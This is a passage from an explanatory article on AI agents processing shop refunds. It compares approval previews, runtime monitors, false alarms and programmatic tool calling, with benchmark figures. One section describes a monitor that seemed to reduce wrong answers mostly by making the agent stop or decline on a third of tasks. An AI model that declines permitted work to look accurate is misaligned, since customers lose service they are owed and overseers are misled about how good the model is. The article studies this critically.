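The inputs alone may not reveal a mistake. A clerk who sees only "order 1043, $129.00" has no reason to object. A useful preview would also show the name on the order, the name of the customer who wrote in, the goods, and the card that will receive the money. The clerk could then notice that one name is "Anna Berg" and the other is "Anne Berg". The harness should take these details from the database, because a preview written by the agent could repeat its misreading.

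A person can't check everything. Approving 1,000 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and someone who has approved hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them. The shop could let small refunds through automatically and ask for approval when the amount is large, a check has failed or the money would be hard to recover. For other actions, a delay can replace the approval. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, which gives people time to notice the mistake.

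### False alarms and refusals

Checks in ordinary code are fast and cost much less than checks that use a model. Gurram's rule-based monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, for an agent that took 11 steps. In *Outcome Monitors*, the automatic notes raised the cost of a run by 7%, while a second model that reviewed each planned call raised it by 498%.

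False alarms can be a bigger problem than delay. Suppose again that 10 of a shop's 1,000 lookups return a wrong value. At the rates measured for the learned rules, the program would flag about 8 of the 10 wrong results and 14 of the 990 correct ones. More than a third of its warnings would be right, compared with the 2% calculated earlier for the agents' own reports. At the 46% detection rate for unfamiliar faults, about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

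A false alarm can also lead an agent away from a correct answer. In 114 pairs of runs without a fault, the notes in *Outcome Monitors* turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. The average effect was zero, but the true effect could be a loss of up to 5.26 points. The gain in runs with a fault could be as low as 11.25 points. If a share π of tasks has a fault, these pessimistic figures balance when:

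11.25π = 5.26(1 − π), so π ≈ 0.32

On these assumptions, the notes would help only if about a third of tasks had a fault, which is more than a sensible shop would tolerate. Before turning on such a system, the shop should therefore measure how its agent behaves after false alarms.

Safeguards can also seem to work because they make the agent decline to answer. Gurram's monitor stopped a run after the second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it stopped 33.5% of 600 tasks. The share of tasks with a wrong answer, as measured by simple text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

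Most of this improvement would have happened if the monitor had stopped tasks at random. Stopping a random 33.5% would leave wrong answers in:

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

So the monitor's choice of tasks accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points.

The monitor did even worse when Gurram scored the runs with the stricter validator. Of the 186 checkable tasks that the monitor stopped, the agent had answered 100 wrongly in a run without the monitor. Stopping the same number of checkable tasks at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong answers. The two sets of runs took place two days apart, and GPT-4o mini varies between identical runs, but there is no sign in these results that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

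The number check was the weaker rule. It often stopped correct answers, partly because it required list numbering and parts of dates to appear in the results. The monitor also couldn't detect the wrong arguments that Gurram planted, since those calls ran normally.

By contrast, correct answers increased and honest failures fell with the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues, so it doesn't seem to work mainly by declining to answer. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave fewer correct answers and had many more honest failures. A shop can make the same comparison by separately counting correct refunds, wrong refunds and cases passed to a person. When a refund can't be reversed, passing more cases to a person may be worthwhile.

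Fixing the cause of an error can help more than stopping the agent afterwards. Gurram's harness didn't at first show the agents which parameters each tool required. Once it did, most of the malformed calls disappeared, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. After that, few runs triggered the rule that stopped them after two errors.

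## Can software handle the data so that the model need not read it?

A shop can avoid many reading errors by having ordinary software process the data. The model writes a short program or picks an operation, and the software filters the records, adds up the amounts and copies the order numbers. The model then reads only the result. Agents seem to need little of the raw data. In the benchmark runs analysed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used an average of 27% of the tokens in their tool results.

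### Anna's refund in code

For Anna's request, the model could write a program like this:

```
orders = empty list
page = first page
repeat
    result = list_returned_orders("Berg", page)
    add result.orders to orders
    page = result.next_page
until page is null

due = orders where customer = login.name and refunded_on is null
for each order in due
    propose_refund(order)
print count of due, sum of amount_cents in due / 100
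```

The program would run as follows:

1. The first request returns orders 1041, 1042 and 1043 and the marker for page two. The second returns order 1044 and no marker, so the loop ends.
2. The filter keeps orders 1042 and 1044. It drops 1041, which has a refund date, and 1043, which is Anne's.
3. The refund tool receives each record whole. Code inside the tool takes out the order number and the amount and converts cents to dollars. The harness can then run its usual checks before it pays.
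4. The program prints 2 and 75.99, which is all the model sees.

This program can't attach Anne's amount to Anna's order, because it keeps each record's fields together. It also can't miscopy an order number, as models sometimes do with long strings. But the result still depends on the model writing the right program and the tool returning the right data.

### Passing values by reference

In the third step, the model writes only the word `order`, which refers to a record in the program's memory, so it never types 1042. Programmers call this passing a value by reference.

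An agent that makes ordinary tool calls can also pass data between tools without reading it. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes a wrapper around each tool that stores large outputs outside the context and gives the model a short pointer. When the model uses the pointer as an argument in its next call, the wrapper replaces it with the stored value. The model can still choose the wrong pointer, but it no longer has to copy the data.

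*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the model sees only a preview of each large value. For a list of 100 numbers, the preview gives the length, the first five numbers and the last five, but the model's code can work on all 100. In the paper's example of a support agent, the refund rule (the goods must have arrived within the last 30 days) is written in ordinary code, which the model calls instead of doing the date arithmetic itself.

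Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, passed 97.9% of 4,400 test runs with this interface. The tests show that current models can work with references, but without a comparison to ordinary tool calls, they don't show how many reading errors the method prevents.

References also create a new risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may never follow a reference, or may load an excerpt that leaves out the decisive line.

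### Code compared with direct answers

Kate and colleagues had 15 models answer their questions about real JSON directly in one test and by writing a Python function to compute the answer in another. They report that code was more accurate overall for 13 models, and for all 15 on filtering and aggregation. Direct answers were better for 10 models on questions that asked for a single value.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches for three of the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier:

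| Model | Method | Single value | Filtering | Aggregation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct answer | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| | Code | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| | Code, with schema | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| | Code | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| | Code, with schema | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
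| GPT-oss-120b | Direct answer | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| | Code | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| | Code, with schema | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 | 83.2 |

The detailed results are slightly less favourable to code than the summary. Without a schema, code did better overall than direct answers for 12 models, and two models did better with direct answers on at least one of the harder kinds of question. With a schema, code did better on filtering and aggregation for every model.

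The strict scoring of wordy answers also favoured code. Under a more lenient score, direct answers beat code on filtering for 6 of the 15 models and on aggregation for 5. These numbers rose to 8 and 10 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. Many current models reason before they answer, so code may help them less than the 2025 scores suggest.

The harness could choose between direct answers and code for each question. When GPT-4o switched from direct answers to code, with a schema in both cases, 40% of its aggregation answers changed from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. For single values, 1% changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. But the harness would have to classify each question first, and the best model that Kate and colleagues tried for this classified 80% correctly.

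### What the model needs to know to write the code

A model can't write a correct filter if it doesn't know what the fields are called or what their values look like. In the comparison by Kate and colleagues, adding a schema raised the overall score by up to about 12 percentage points when models wrote code, but it helped only 7 of the 15 models when they answered directly.

The models in these tests also saw the full JSON while they wrote the code. Kate and colleagues then tried giving them the schema with a shortened result, which kept one element of each list, or with no result. Every model did best with the full result, and the shortened one was better than none. A schema can leave out important details. In one case, the schema described a price as text, and only the data showed that every price began with "USD".

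One element may not be enough either. A Berg list shortened in this way would contain only order 1041, which has a refund date. The model wouldn't learn that the field is `null` for unpaid orders unless the schema included that information. A harness could include one paid and one unpaid order instead.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested newer open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. The models either made ordinary tool calls or wrote programs and saw only the output. In the main test, each tool came with a description of what it returns, such as the names and types of the fields. Rai then removed these descriptions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

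| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Without the descriptions, two of the three models did worse with code than with ordinary tool calls, so a shop should document what its tools return before it switches to code. Gemma's small gain in the main test could be chance. Other shops may see different results, because the tasks came from only 21 templates, the models ran with reasoning off, and Rai wrote the descriptions by hand.

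### Programmatic tool calling

The major AI labs now offer this method as a product feature called programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the model's context, and the model has to add them up. With the new feature, Claude writes a Python program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and returns only the two or three people over budget. In OpenAI's similar feature, introduced with GPT-5.6, the model writes JavaScript.

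Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports gains in web search when Claude writes code to filter the results before reading them. *Programmatic tool calling*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, reports two tests that showed no change.

| Test | Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge retrieval | Claude, version not given | 25.6% | 28.5% |
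| General assistant tasks | Claude, version not given | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Finding one hard-to-find fact online | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Finding one hard-to-find fact online | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| Project management with 75 tools | Claude, version not given | No change | No change |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Claude, version not given | No change | No change |

The largest gains came in web search, where most of the text is irrelevant. In customer service, the setting closest to Anna's case, the feature did not change accuracy but raised costs by about 8%. Agents in that benchmark make only one or two calls per turn, so code has few results to combine. A shop might gain more on requests that involve long order lists. None of these tests separates reading errors from other failures.

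Independent tests have had mixed results. *E-Bench* (2026) found that code greatly reduced tool calls on the most tool-heavy tasks and often improved scores. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with ordinary calls for 14 models, and 11 did at least as well with code. The other three, all older GPT models, lost 20 to 27 percentage points, mainly because their scripts had broken line breaks and failed with a visible error. The study doesn't show how well models read results, because its simulated tools returned only the arguments they had received.

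OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to use ordinary calls when one lookup is enough, when each result requires fresh judgement, or when nobody knows the result's format in advance. It also recommends ordinary calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, which is why the program for Anna only proposes refunds.

### Checking the operations against the data

A program can run without an error and still answer the wrong question. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built a system called RADAR that catches some of these mistakes. The agent works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column or running a database query. For each operation, the agent has to state its inputs and settings, and RADAR records what came back. It then compares later queries with these records before they run:

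- The agent filters for the country "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the real values.
- The agent combines two tables without specifying which rows belong together. Another system did this with two top-five rankings and produced 25 rows. RADAR asks for a matching rule.
- The agent uses a column name that doesn't exist in any of the tables. RADAR rejects the query.

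The first check applies only if RADAR has every value in the column, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down. If a filter returns no rows, RADAR reports possible reasons but lets the agent decide, since an empty result can be correct.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other systems on three data analysis benchmarks. All of them used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main tests:

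| Benchmark | Tasks | Best other system | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 104 | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| KramaBench, with the right files supplied | 104 | 58.0% | 74.7% |
| DA-Code | 500 | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep | 450 | 32.9% | 52.4% |

A silent error is a plausible but wrong result with no report of a failure. In 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR, the strongest competitor on most of these tests, made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. With its checks and feedback turned off, RADAR made 377, so the checks and feedback account for much of its improvement over DS-STAR.

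The checks reduced mistakes in transforming data much more than mistakes in choosing it. Transformation mistakes, such as combining tables incorrectly, fell from 12.4% of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR. Mistakes in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. In the refund example, RADAR could reject a filter for "A. Berg" if the list contained only "Anna Berg" and "Anne Berg", but it would accept a filter for "Anne Berg", even if she were the wrong person, because that name exists.

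### What the model still has to get right

Code can mishandle prices stored as text without crashing. Suppose the shop's tool returned "USD 45.99" instead of 4599 cents. The coding prompts that Kate and colleagues used told models to remove non-numeric characters from such values and convert them to integers. Taken literally, that instruction also removes the decimal point, so the program would read the price as 4599 and might refund $4,599.00. A JavaScript program that looked for refunds below $50 would compare the text "USD 45.99" with the number 50, get false, and skip the order without an error.

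In the study by Kate and colleagues, almost none of the wrong answers that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced with code came from programs that crashed, so error messages would catch few of these mistakes.

The model also still chooses which fields to use. If the shop's records had both `amount_cents` and `refundable_cents`, a program that used the wrong one would calculate the wrong refund even if its arithmetic were correct. A filter that looked for an empty string instead of `null` would find no unpaid orders, and the agent would tell Anna that the shop owed her nothing.

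Such mistakes can affect every customer whose request goes through the same program. But a programmer can inspect and test the program in advance. For common requests, the shop can write the program itself, so that the model only decides when to run it. The model then can't choose the wrong field, although it can still run the wrong program.

Free text is harder for software to handle. Suppose order 1042 has a note from a clerk: "Customer keeps the lamp, refund half." The program above would ignore the note and propose the full $45.99. It could pass each note to a model and require an answer from a fixed list, such as "full refund", "partial refund" or "ask a clerk", but then a model is reading the data again. The hardest task in the tests by Furgale and colleagues was `sentiment_batch`, which apparently required models to judge the tone of many texts. The six larger models passed it in 77%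 of runs and the four smaller ones in 40%.

Filtering can also hide such a note from the agent. An ordinary tool call would put the note in the agent's context, where the agent might notice it. When code filters the data, the agent sees only what the program prints, so the program should also print any notes attached to the orders it selects.
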